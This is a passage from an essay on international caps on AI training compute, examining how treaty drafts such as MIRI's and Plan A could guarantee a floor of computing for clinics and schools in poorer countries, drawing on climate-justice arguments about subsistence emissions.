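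Gough's way of measuring need would not work well here. He counted something as a necessity if spending on it rose more slowly than income, and by that test private spending on health and education did not count as a necessity. He also describes a better method, in which groups of ordinary British people, advised by experts, agreed on what a decent life requires. They decided, for example, that only families with children need a private car. A country could ask similar groups which public services should have protected computing.

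As long as chips are plentiful, a cap based only on danger gives sensible results for most cases in the table, and nobody has to judge what people need. It allows both the nurse's use and the novelty videos because the models involved are safe. It stops the company that is racing its rival from training a new model, because that model might be dangerous.

A cap based only on danger would forbid the biology model, even if thousands of people were dying in the epidemic and no safer method could produce a vaccine in time. Under Shue's principle, those people have a claim that the racing company lacks. But the model also endangers lives, so the choice is no longer between one person's necessity and another's luxury.

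Duus-Otterström discusses a climate version of this problem, in which a group of people can secure a sufficient level of well-being only by emitting, but their emissions would push the climate past a dangerous tipping point. He suggests that their right to emit might be overridden because the alternative is a catastrophe, because survival matters more than comfort, or because the people harmed may greatly outnumber those who benefit. For the same reasons, an epidemic that kills thousands would not justify a serious risk of a virus that kills millions. The epidemic might still justify letting a few vetted researchers train the model in a secure laboratory, if that made the risk small enough. Shue's principle would then rule out letting patients die to spare governments the expense of the laboratory.

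Need also matters when harmless uses compete for scarce chips. Suppose a cap on chip production raises prices until an advertising company outbids an education ministry for the chips the ministry needs to run its AI tutor for schools. A rule against dangerous uses would not apply here, but Shue's principle would give a reason to intervene, since he meant it to protect poor people from this kind of bidding.

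This problem depends on the kind of cap. A limit on the number of chips could easily cause it. A limit on training runs might do the opposite, because companies that could no longer do their largest runs would have chips to rent out. Schools would then benefit from the cap even without a guaranteed minimum of computing power.

### The latecomer's objection

A treaty could stop frontier training and guarantee computing for clinics and schools everywhere. The students in Benin City would still have their chatbot, but an American company would own the model, employ the engineers who understand it and collect the income from renting it out. Nigeria would have little chance of building its own AI industry. A guarantee limited to basic services could therefore keep poorer countries behind the current leaders.

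Politicians from countries that lead in AI and from countries that lag behind have raised this concern. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (Uribe Terán, 2025, *The AI Race*). Vance was arguing against regulation in general and spoke for the country with the most to lose from it, but latecomers have more reason to make the point. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the same summit that AI's benefits must also reach the places that most lack computing power, talent, data and money.

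Corvino warns of a "carbon aristocracy", in which the very rich carry on as before while high prices force everyone else to cut back. A compute cap could have a similar result if countries that trained powerful models before it took effect could keep using them and nobody else could train an equivalent.

The strength of the objection depends on what the treaty limits. It is strongest against a freeze on chip stocks, which would fix the American share at around 72%. A common ceiling on training runs could help latecomers, because the leaders would have to stop while others caught up. With 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, a country could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. If the ceiling later fell because training methods had improved, a country that knew the new methods could still reach the same capability with less compute, but companies tend to keep such methods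 secret. If the leaders went on using older models trained above the ceiling, latecomers could never legally match them.

A temporary cap raises the same difficulty when it ends, because the countries with the most chips and the most experienced engineers could restart first. A poor country might therefore accept several years of restraint and be no closer to the leaders, unless it had built up its own skills in the meantime.

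Defenders of a cap can reply that a dangerous training run does not become acceptable just because others have already done one. Duus-Otterström gives the same reply to those who emitted little in the past, arguing that avoiding serious harm comes before correcting unfairness. This seems right for frontier training too, since a dangerous model trained in Nigeria would threaten Nigerians as much as anyone.

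But it answers only a demand for dangerous computing. Much computing falls between basic services and the frontier and is neither essential nor especially dangerous, such as a university's research cluster or a local company's crop-disease model. Poorer countries need room for such computing to develop, and treating it as a luxury would deny them much of what the leading countries already have. Where the danger does justify a ban, a partial remedy is for people to share the benefits of any excess, as *Having Too Much* demands. Sharing is easier with AI than with carbon, because many countries can use the same model. They would still have to trust the country that hosts it not to cut them off.

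## What a compute floor would entitle countries to, and when it gives way

Whether a host country may cut others off depends on what a compute floor promises them. Negotiators who agree to protect a clinic's computing could mean that the clinic has permission to use chips in ways the cap would otherwise restrict, or that it is exempt from the costs and inspections other users face. They could also mean that the clinic is guaranteed a supply, so somebody must provide computing if it has none. A clinic could have permission to run its chips and still have to open its server room to inspectors, or it could have both permission and exemption but no chips.

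### Permission without exemption

Climate philosophers often assume that people who are permitted to emit owe nothing for doing so. Vanderheiden, for instance, holds that everyone has a valid claim to emit up to the survival threshold, so nobody is liable for those emissions. Duus-Otterström replies that a person can be permitted to do something and still have to make up for it, like Feinberg's hiker, who broke into a cabin and owed its owner for what he used. The hiker would have been permitted to break in even if he knew he would never pay, although failing to pay would then be a separate wrong. If he were too poor to pay, he would owe nothing, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

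Duus-Otterström calls the hiker's permission qualified, meaning the hiker may act but must make amends if he can. An unqualified permission carries no duty to make amends, and a conditional permission applies only if the person makes them. Most people in rich countries have a qualified permission for their subsistence emissions, since they could pay to offset them or to help climate victims and still live comfortably. The share of the world's population that must make amends depends heavily on the income threshold. It is about 20% if everyone who earns more than $7,500 a year must do so, and 66% if the threshold is $4,045.

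A clinic that runs an existing model has no comparable damage to repair. But it burdens others with uncertainty, because nobody outside the building can tell whether its chips are being used to advise nurses or to train a banned model. The clinic therefore owes other people a chance to check how the chips are used.

How much checking is reasonable depends on the number of chips. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, any connected set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have to register these chips within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chip. A country of 50 million that needed 36 H100s for its clinics and 3,100 for its schools would have to follow these rules for both. The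 draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach, according to its figures. At that rate, the clinics' chips would take about 11 months and the schools' chips less than four days.

Given these numbers, the two services should probably have different rules. Clinics could have a qualified permission. If the ministry files its register late, it has failed in a duty, but the nurses keep their system while officials resolve the matter. Chips for schools need a conditional permission, with inspectors in place before anyone switches them on. Duus-Otterström would not make subsistence emissions conditional in this way, because nobody can reasonably expect people to go without them. School chips are different because a tutor can run on chips in another country during a dispute, and because no later payment would undo the release of a dangerous model.

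Inspections also cost money. The members of the draft's governing council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the coalition's regular budget, so a poor country would pay no dues. It would still have to house its chips in a declared building, maintain the register and wait for approval before bringing in a replacement server. The reasoning in the cabin case implies that a German ambulance service should bear such costs itself, while the treaty body should reimburse a ministry that could pay only by cutting care. In an emergency, owners could move chips first and report it afterwards, but only for reasons of safety or security, and the floor's terms should make clear that replacing a failed clinic server qualifies.

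A refund would not make up for lost independence. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that outside monitoring of shared computing could limit poorer countries' freedom to use it for their own goals. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions that improved global security but left a lasting and increasingly resented inequality. The best answer is probably to inspect everyone, because a ministry with 36 chips would have good reason to refuse inspectors who don't also visit a company with 100,000 in Virginia.

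### Permission without chips

Low-income countries have hardly any data centres, so permission alone would give most of them very little. Permission helps more in the climate case. The poor household with the kerosene stove could already cook, so exempting it from the new fuel charge fully protected what it had. A clinic that has never had AI would lose nothing when a cap took effect, but permission to use chips would not help it because it cannot afford them.

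Permission protects clinics like Penda's, which already buy AI advice and could lose it under a badly written cap. It also lets a ministry buy chips later if it finds the money. In the terms of *Basic Rights*, permission meets the duty not to deprive people of subsistence, but the duty to help people who lack it requires someone to supply what they need.

One objection to a compute floor is that the market will supply the computing power anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, because the price of running models has fallen fast and people in most countries can download good ones free. They also point out that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. If prices keep falling, a guarantee will cost its sponsors little. But a cap on chips could stop prices from falling, so countries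 that accept the cap have reason to want a written guarantee.

### Chips, computing time or a working service

Tim Hayward's objection to emissions rights is a reason to define a guaranteed supply of computing power in some unit other than chips, the obvious choice. He holds that people have a right to the means to a decent life but no right to pollute. In *Human Rights Versus Emissions Rights*, he argued that a right to pollute would conflict with people's strong claim to an adequate environment. He proposed instead sharing out "ecological space", a broader measure that covers people's use of natural resources and environmental services, including the planet's capacity to absorb carbon.

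Only part of this objection applies to computing. Apart from the effects of its electricity use, running an AI reading tutor does not damage anyone's environment as burning coal does, so a right to computing would contradict another right less directly. But Hayward's point about means applies fully, since chips matter only as a means to things like health care and schooling. If a treaty promised every country the same number of chips per person, some chips would go to places with plenty of doctors and others to places with no electricity to run them.

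Hayward later warned that any settled unit of account, though policy makers want one, treats very different things as equal and leaves room for manipulation. An H100-hour counts the same whether a nurse receives good advice or the connection drops before the answer arrives, so a rich country could deliver every hour it had promised without helping any patients.

Dennis and colleagues use the term benefit sharing for efforts to widen international access to the benefits of AI. They divide the options into sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns. For a compute floor, this leaves four things that a treaty could promise:

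| What the floor provides | What the country still needs | How the supply could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Electricity, engineers, software and a model | The chips wear out and nobody will sell replacements |
| Time on rented chips | A connection, engineers and a model | The owner suspends the account |
| A working service, such as medical advice by phone | A phone signal and trained staff | The provider withdraws the service or changes the model |
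| Money | A seller with capacity to spare | Prices rise or the donor stops paying |

Chips give a country the most control. It can use them to run one model and later adapt another, or to start the local industry that latecomers want. That control also makes chips the hardest option to reconcile with a cap. Sharing them could also encourage racing, because a country that sees the gap to the leaders narrow may decide to try to catch up.

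Rented time is easier to adjust as needs change, and the owner of the chips can check roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. Governments could pool chips, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, and give time on them to users who meet agreed criteria. But rented time reaches only people with a connection. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of city residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Computing time would therefore mostly help cities, although doctors are usually scarcer in the countryside. A voice line like the one on trial in Nigeria could reach villages that a web service would miss.

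Money is the most flexible option, since a ministry could spend it on wells or teachers if those would do more good. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level. But under a cap that fixes the number of chips, countries with money may still be unable to buy computing. If every poor country receives cash and they all bid for the same chips, much of the cash ends up with the chips' owners.

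The claim is therefore best understood as a claim to a working service, such as a medical advice line that answers within a minute and meets a tested standard of accuracy. Chips, rented computing time and money are ways of providing it, and the right mix will differ between countries. This is less than many governments want, because it does not include the power to build their own systems, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. There are good reasons to support that aim, but they concern development and fairness between countries rather than subsistence.

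### Guarding against withdrawal

A country that uses a remote service depends on its supplier to keep providing it, and suppliers have different motives. According to Dennis and colleagues, some supporters of benefit sharing want faster development in poor countries, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Governments of leading AI countries may also want allies, customers for their companies, or partners in a safety agreement. A supplier who wants an ally has a reason to stop the service if the recipient votes against the supplier's position at the United Nations, but a supplier who wants to reduce child deaths does not.

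The motive of securing a safety agreement is especially relevant to a cap, because a country without chips has little reason to accept limits on them. The leading powers could offer it access to AI in exchange for accepting. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger of weapons. But if the leading powers cut off access when a government breaks the rules, sick children would lose their medical advice because of a decision by their defence ministry.

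A treaty could avoid this by separating rewards from the floor. Chips, training for engineers and any computing beyond the guaranteed services could depend on compliance. The guaranteed services would continue even if the government cheated, but they would run on chips abroad that the government did not control. Countries that never sign need the same arrangement. The draft treaty would deny them AI chips, which seems acceptable on Shue's principle only if their clinics can still use a service based elsewhere.

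Losing access to a foreign AI service clearly counts as one of the standard threats against which Shue demands a social guarantee. In January 2025, people in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela could not officially use ChatGPT. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading country could also let others become dependent on its models, then threaten to cut them off unless they changed their policies. Another danger they describe is that it could restrict trade that would have happened anyway and demand concessions to lift the restriction. Promises are weak protection, to judge by foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

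Withdrawing help can leave people worse off than never providing it, as in the earlier example of the benefits agency that closed its counters. A guarantee therefore has to include a plan for when a supplier fails. The treaty could require contracts with suppliers in at least two rival countries, a long notice period, and a copy of a downloadable model that another host can start running at once. Clinics would also need to keep their printed protocols and practise using them.

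For health, a ministry could own the hardware. The draft treaty put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 36 would cost roughly $1.1 million, plus a building, power and staff. The 3,100 chips for schools would cost almost $100 million and would worry inspectors far more. Schools could also teach from books for a month if a supplier withdrew, while a nurse with a very sick patient cannot wait. It therefore makes sense to keep the clinics' chips at home or with a trusted neighbour and rent the schools' computing.

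Owning chips would not end the dependence, because a few companies control essential steps in making them, but it would slow the damage. A supplier can stop a clinic's system within minutes by closing a cloud account, whereas if it refused to sell new chips, the ministry would probably have a few years to find another source.

### Subsistence rights when the carbon budget runs out

A guarantee is also insecure if other countries may override it for safety. Climate philosophers face this problem because the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit without warming the planet past a given temperature, is nearly exhausted. When Shue first wrote about subsistence emissions, the debate was about yearly emissions, and rich countries could let poor ones emit more by cutting their own. With a fixed total, every tonne from a cooking fire permanently uses up part of what remains,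 and subsistence emissions alone might exceed it.

Clean energy for everyone would remove the conflict, as Shue says, but rich countries have not provided it. The political theorist Alex McLaughlin starts from this failure in *The limit of climate justice*, which uses "the limit" to name the principle that very badly off people should not bear the burden of preventing climate change. If nobody supplies an alternative to fossil fuel, this principle appears to require that poor people keep emitting, however much that harms others. McLaughlin abandons Shue's version of the principle because of this harm.

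McLaughlin's replacement, "the exemption", still shields people below a minimal threshold from the costs of cutting emissions, even when the emissions they need do some harm. McLaughlin would concede that this protection ends at some level of total harm, and the exact level does not matter as long as there is one. Defenders of an absolute rule object that any such level would look arbitrary, but McLaughlin does not find this entirely convincing. A town needs a speed limit even though the number is arbitrary in the same sense, since nothing special happens at exactly 50 kilometres an hour.

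McLaughlin's exemption covers only people who are already below the minimum or would fall below it, whereas the one Duus-Otterström rejects would also excuse rich people from owing anything for their subsistence emissions. Both views would spare the household with the kerosene stove and let a government charge the rich driver, even for fuel needed to reach a hospital. *Climate Change Burden Sharing* (McLaughlin 2019) combines the exemption with a principle that people should pay according to their means. Much of the apparent conflict between subsistence and the climate is then about whether the rich will pay. Duus-Otterström agrees that amends from the better-off would reduce the conflict, but he does not claim that they would remove it.

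A similar problem arises for computing because training methods keep improving, even though clinics do not use up a fixed stock of safe computing.

### How a fixed floor becomes more dangerous

The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the same chips could train a model that would take 27 times as much compute today. Running at 40% of their top speed, 3,100 H100s would now need about two years and seven months for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. In three years, they could train an equally capable model in about five weeks.

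Newer estimates vary widely, and many are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models on a common capability scale and looked for those that reached a given level with less compute than any earlier model. By this method, the compute needed fell by a factor of two to 400 a year, with a median of about ten, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

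| Yearly fall in compute needed | Growth over three years in what a fixed floor can train | H100s needed today to match 3,100 H100s in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 25,000 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 84,000 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 670,000 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 3.1 million |

Small clusters may gain less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both helped large training runs more than small ones, so a ministry with a few dozen chips would probably not get the full 27-fold gain, although a country with thousands might come closer.

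The limits on unmonitored chips would also have to tighten. If training efficiency tripled every year, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 within three years to give the same protection. *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. At that point, taking chips away from clinics would achieve little, because millions of gaming computers would be just as dangerous. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

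Better methods make the guaranteed services cheaper too. A smaller model can do the work of an older, larger one, so each consultation needs less computing. If the need also fell threefold a year, the schools would require only about 115 chips after three years instead of 3,100. Those 115 chips could train no more capable a model than 3,100 can today. More generally, if the floor covers a fixed amount of service, then

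danger after t years = danger today × (yearly gain in training ÷ yearly gain in running)^t

Here "danger" means the capability someone could produce by diverting the floor's chips to training, measured by the compute needed to produce it today. Suppose the compute needed to run a service only halved each year, while the compute needed for training fell to a third. After three years, the schools would still need about 390 chips, and the danger would be about 3.4 times as great. That is much less than the 27-fold increase if the number of chips had stayed the same.

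The saving in compute lasts only if the standard of service stays fixed. Ministries will want better tutors as they become available, and people will expect more of a decent education as rich countries' schools improve. A treaty could allow for this by requiring a review of the standard every few years, but it should not promise everyone the best model available, because the compute floor might then never shrink.

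### What should give way first

The simplest rule is absolute priority, under which nobody may reduce the floor for any reason. Its great advantage is that officials in Washington or Beijing could not take a clinic's chips by citing safety. But if the floor is a fixed number of chips, the rule becomes dangerous as methods improve, because the same chips can then produce more capable AI. Shue's principle does not support absolute priority either, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people who depend on the floor.

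A second possibility, following McLaughlin, is to protect the floor until the risk passes some threshold. Suppose the chips support services that save 1,000 lives a year, but misusing the chips could cause a disaster that kills a million people. If only lives count, the floor should give way once the yearly chance of the disaster exceeds one in a thousand. But nobody knows how to estimate such a chance that accurately. The draft treaty limits compute because nobody can confidently predict, before a new model is trained, what it will be able to do.

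Somebody would have to decide when the floor gives way, and the draft gives most of the power to the countries with the most computing. The head of its technical body could tighten certain limits at once if waiting would be a security risk. After 30 days, the change would need the approval of the governing council, where the United States and China could each veto it. This emergency power is sensible for training limits. If it also covered the floor, the United States and China, which have the most to gain from other countries' dependence, could extend an emergency for as long as they both agreed. A panel that included countries relying on the floor would be better placed to decide when it should give way.

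Defining the floor by services would avoid most of these disputes, because a country can lose its chips without losing its medical advice. If 3,100 chips in a ministry's data centre became too dangerous, inspectors could first visit more often. If that were not enough, the treaty body could move the work to chips abroad, under the arrangements against withdrawal described earlier. The service would keep almost absolute priority, but where the chips are and who controls them would depend on whether the risk passed a threshold.

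Even so, a country that gives up its chips loses independence, probably through no fault of its own. In McLaughlin's climate case, poor people's emissions conflict with the emissions budget largely because rich countries failed to do their part. Similarly, a clinic's chips would become more dangerous mainly because researchers at leading companies had found better ways to train models. Those companies and their governments should pay for the move. Duus-Otterstrom's precautionary argument also implies that the leading countries should restrict dangerous research early, while there is still room for everyone's basic services, so that they do not have to ask clinics to give way later.

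In rare cases, the service might have to stop. Researchers might discover that the model nurses use for advice can also help people make a biological weapon, and that no available safeguard prevents this. The treaty body should then replace it with an older or narrower model, even if the advice becomes somewhat worse. If no safe model could do the job, shutting the service down could be justified, but the cabin case would then apply in reverse. The rest of the world would have taken something from the clinic's patients to protect itself and would owe them a replacement, such as more doctors.

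## What draft limits and past controls exempt

The most detailed draft of a compute cap protects clinics mainly by exempting small amounts of computing, and it does not promise to replace what patients lose. The chip export limits that the United States adopted in January 2025 protected clinics in the same way. Some drafts also let officials grant exceptions for named purposes, such as medicine, but do not require them to.

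### Training limits in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It wants to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people go on using the AI they already have. Its training limits depend on the number of operations:

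| Size of the run | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

MIRI set the ceiling for new models slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025. The ceiling is this low because many existing models are already powerful. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using downloaded copies, but they can stop the large training runs that would make those models much more capable.

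To get approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP, a ministry would have to give the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and consent in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. If the data included patient records, foreign officials could read them under supervision but not take them away. A ministry that thought a refusal unfair could complain only to the governing council, which includes the same two countries.

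### Three runs that a ministry might want

The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token shows where these limits would fall:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The table compares this with two larger runs and shows how long each would take on 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. A cluster of 16 H100s is the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored.

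| Run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 | 8 days | Free |
| Adapt the same model on 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | 11 weeks | Needs approval |
| Train a new 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 years | Needs approval |

A ministry could adapt the 70-billion-parameter model on up to about 24 billion tokens without seeking permission. Clinic notes, textbooks and treatment guidelines would rarely total that much. The 100-billion-token run is closer to what is needed to teach the model a new language thoroughly, and many under-served languages probably do not have that much text.

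The 8-billion-parameter run would produce a national model from scratch. No under-served language has 15 trillion tokens of text, so most of the training would have to use English, Chinese and other widely written languages. The ministry could instead take an existing model of the same size and train it further on up to about 200 billion tokens of local text without approval. For language models, the compute allowed without approval therefore roughly matches the definition of subsistence compute, because the run that needs approval uses far more than the clinics require.

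The match could disappear if the technical body has to lower the limits as training methods improve. If it cut every threshold to a third of its previous level each year, the free range would end at 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP after one year, and even the smallest run in the table would need approval. After three years, the ceiling for further training would be 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the same run would be illegal. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to make such cuts unnecessary, but a ministry would be unwise to count on that.

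### The exception for medical technology

Article IV(4) lets the technical body "authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The governing council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall him or her at any time. Either the United States or China could veto any carve-out.

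The draft's exception is much weaker than the social guarantee that Shue demanded for subsistence. A health ministry may ask for an exception, but the draft does not oblige anyone to grant it, give reasons for refusing or answer by a certain date. China or the United States could block a run in a country that had criticised it. A better rule would approve a public-health run automatically after, say, 30 days unless inspectors explained in writing why it was dangerous. That would keep the safety check but make it harder to use a refusal as a bargaining tool.

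The term "medical technology" is also hard to apply to language models. A program that reads chest X-rays clearly qualifies. The system that advises Nairobi's clinical officers runs on a general model that can also write software, so training a better one would advance both medicine and general AI. Article VIII encourages research on medical diagnosis and drug discovery only if it does not advance general capabilities. A ministry would find it easier to get permission for an X-ray reader than for the kind of adviser researchers have tested in Kenya. Schools have a weaker case because the list of carve-outs does not mention education. A language tutor would have to qualify as one of the other safe activities.

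A model's field is also a poor guide to its danger. A biology model that might help design either a vaccine or a deadlier virus is medical technology. The word "medical" doesn't establish who needs the model or what harm it could do, and the Director-General would still have to judge its safety.

### Running models, inside and outside the agreement

Clinics mostly need inference, which the MIRI draft allows as long as inspectors can confirm that the chips are not training a banned model. If they cannot confirm this, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off, with no exception for hospitals. The draft mentions essential services only in the article on sabotage and military strikes against suspected violators, which says countries should limit harm to such services where practical.

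A ministry could reduce this risk by spreading its chips across several sites. It could divide the 36 H100s that would serve the clinics of a country of 50 million among three cities, with 12 in each. Twelve are enough to hold a model that needs a little over eight, and each site would stay below the limit of 16. The sites would have to work independently, since the draft counts chips that share a workload as one cluster. The draft also forbids owners from breaking up an existing cluster to escape monitoring, so the ministry would have to plan separate sites from the start or seek permission.

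Countries outside the agreement would fare much worse. Members would deny them AI chips and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre or finer processes. That definition covers the processors in most phones and laptops, so a clinic in one of these countries could have trouble replacing even the devices on which it receives AI advice.

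The draft would still let outsiders rent computing in member countries, but MIRI's commentary suggests that members could stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A member that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable every cluster above the limit, including those in its hospitals.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes another condition, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international body had certified its rules for frontier AI. Access to chips is meant to reward countries for regulating. A rich country can hire the staff to pass the review, but a poor one might fail because it has no AI regulator, even if nobody there wants to train a frontier model. A country that imports only a few dozen chips for public services should not need a full set of frontier rules.

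### Other drafts and their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four specified compute thresholds: MIRI's proposal; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti also wrote a draft treaty with Akash Wasil, which has its own thresholds. The table converts limits on processing speed into numbers of H100s.

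| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Limits on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and Wasil treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Governments report large concentrations |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No threshold |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
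| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

The two proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would barely affect public services. Under both, the 36 chips for clinics would need no licence, but the 3,100 for schools would. All three training runs would be far below the size at which regulation starts, though *A Narrow Path* might still require a licence for the smaller two, because it also regulates changes of any size that make an existing model more capable. These proposals combine generous exemptions with looser caps, so a company could do a run of 10^26 FLOP with a licence, which is 100 times MIRI's ceiling.

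The Miotti and Wasil treaty could harm clinics the most, even though its ceiling is the same as MIRI's. It bans using AI systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, and it makes no exception for existing models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the ceiling, so the treaty, read literally, would forbid a nurse to consult such a model. Even a clinic that used the 8-billion-parameter model would have to show that it followed suitable safeguards. This may be an oversight in a short draft, but negotiators who copied the wording would shut down services that MIRI deliberately allows.

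The same treaty has the more explicit promise to share benefits, under which its members would work together in good faith so that the benefits of safe AI reach people around the world. It sets no amount or deadline and makes no body responsible for keeping the promise. The MIRI draft has no article on poorer countries' needs. Its preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, and an appendix on how the agreement might develop suggests pooling resources so that countries do not each need a full AI programme. Neither passage would help a ministry that had no chips and no money to rent them.

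### Plan A and a market in computing

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 without freezing computing. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), AI in the scenario becomes so productive that governments use a cap-and-trade scheme for compute to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. As an earlier step, the project suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development.

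A market in compute could price out poor countries' schools, much as Shue feared that carbon trading would price out poor households. In the scenario, the scheme's proceeds fund a dividend to citizens, but non-tradable permits for public services would protect those services more reliably.

Plan A does more than the MIRI draft to spread computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, middle powers would receive a share of compute in return for joining, and companies would have to publish their training methods so that others could build comparable models. In the scenario, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. That would help a country such as Brazil, but it is less clear why anyone would offer the same terms to Malawi, which has little to bargain with.

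*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to allow. In the scenario, practices end up banned when most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe. One of the scenario's contributors replied that the loose arrangement was deliberate and would still be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. For clinics, the weighting matters more than the looseness, because a rule that protects basic services only when powerful countries agree gives the least protection to the people who need it most.

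The same review describes a worldwide limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what people ask. Clinics in low- and middle-income countries would need about 4,700 chips, at 36 for every 50 million people, so medical questions could stay private if other consumers left enough capacity. Schools would need about 400,000, which exceeds the limit, so children's conversations with a tutor would have weaker privacy protection unless governments raised it. The contributor who replied said the plan would still work with much more private computing.

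Plan A would also stop companies from releasing new open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) after 2030, though people could keep those they already had. A clinic that kept one as a backup in case its supplier withdrew would be less protected over time, as the model became outdated. Another provision could cause a sudden loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, countries should destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could use them in a renewed race. A ministry should therefore avoid relying entirely on one of those data centres.

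### How costs could reach a clinic

A clinic can keep every permission it needs and still lose service if a cap makes computing more expensive or harder to reach. Under the MIRI draft, large data centres could stay where they are, but clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100s would generally have to move to a smaller number of guarded sites. Each site might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights, so that inspectors could reach it. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity. Distance would hardly slow written advice, because text uses very little bandwidth. But a hospital that had relied on its own server to keep working through internet failures could no longer do so after the server moved.

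Inspection would be cheap for a large data centre and expensive for a small one, relative to their other costs. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Staff would be an additional cost. If two resident inspectors together cost $300,000 a year, they would add less than 1% to the $54 million yearly cost of the schools' chips but almost half to the $630,000 yearly cost of the clinics' chips. A ministry that had to pay for inspection itself would have a strong reason to put all its chips in one place, even if three small sites would be more reliable.

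Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would add a few percent to the price of AI chips, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 5% increase in under two months.

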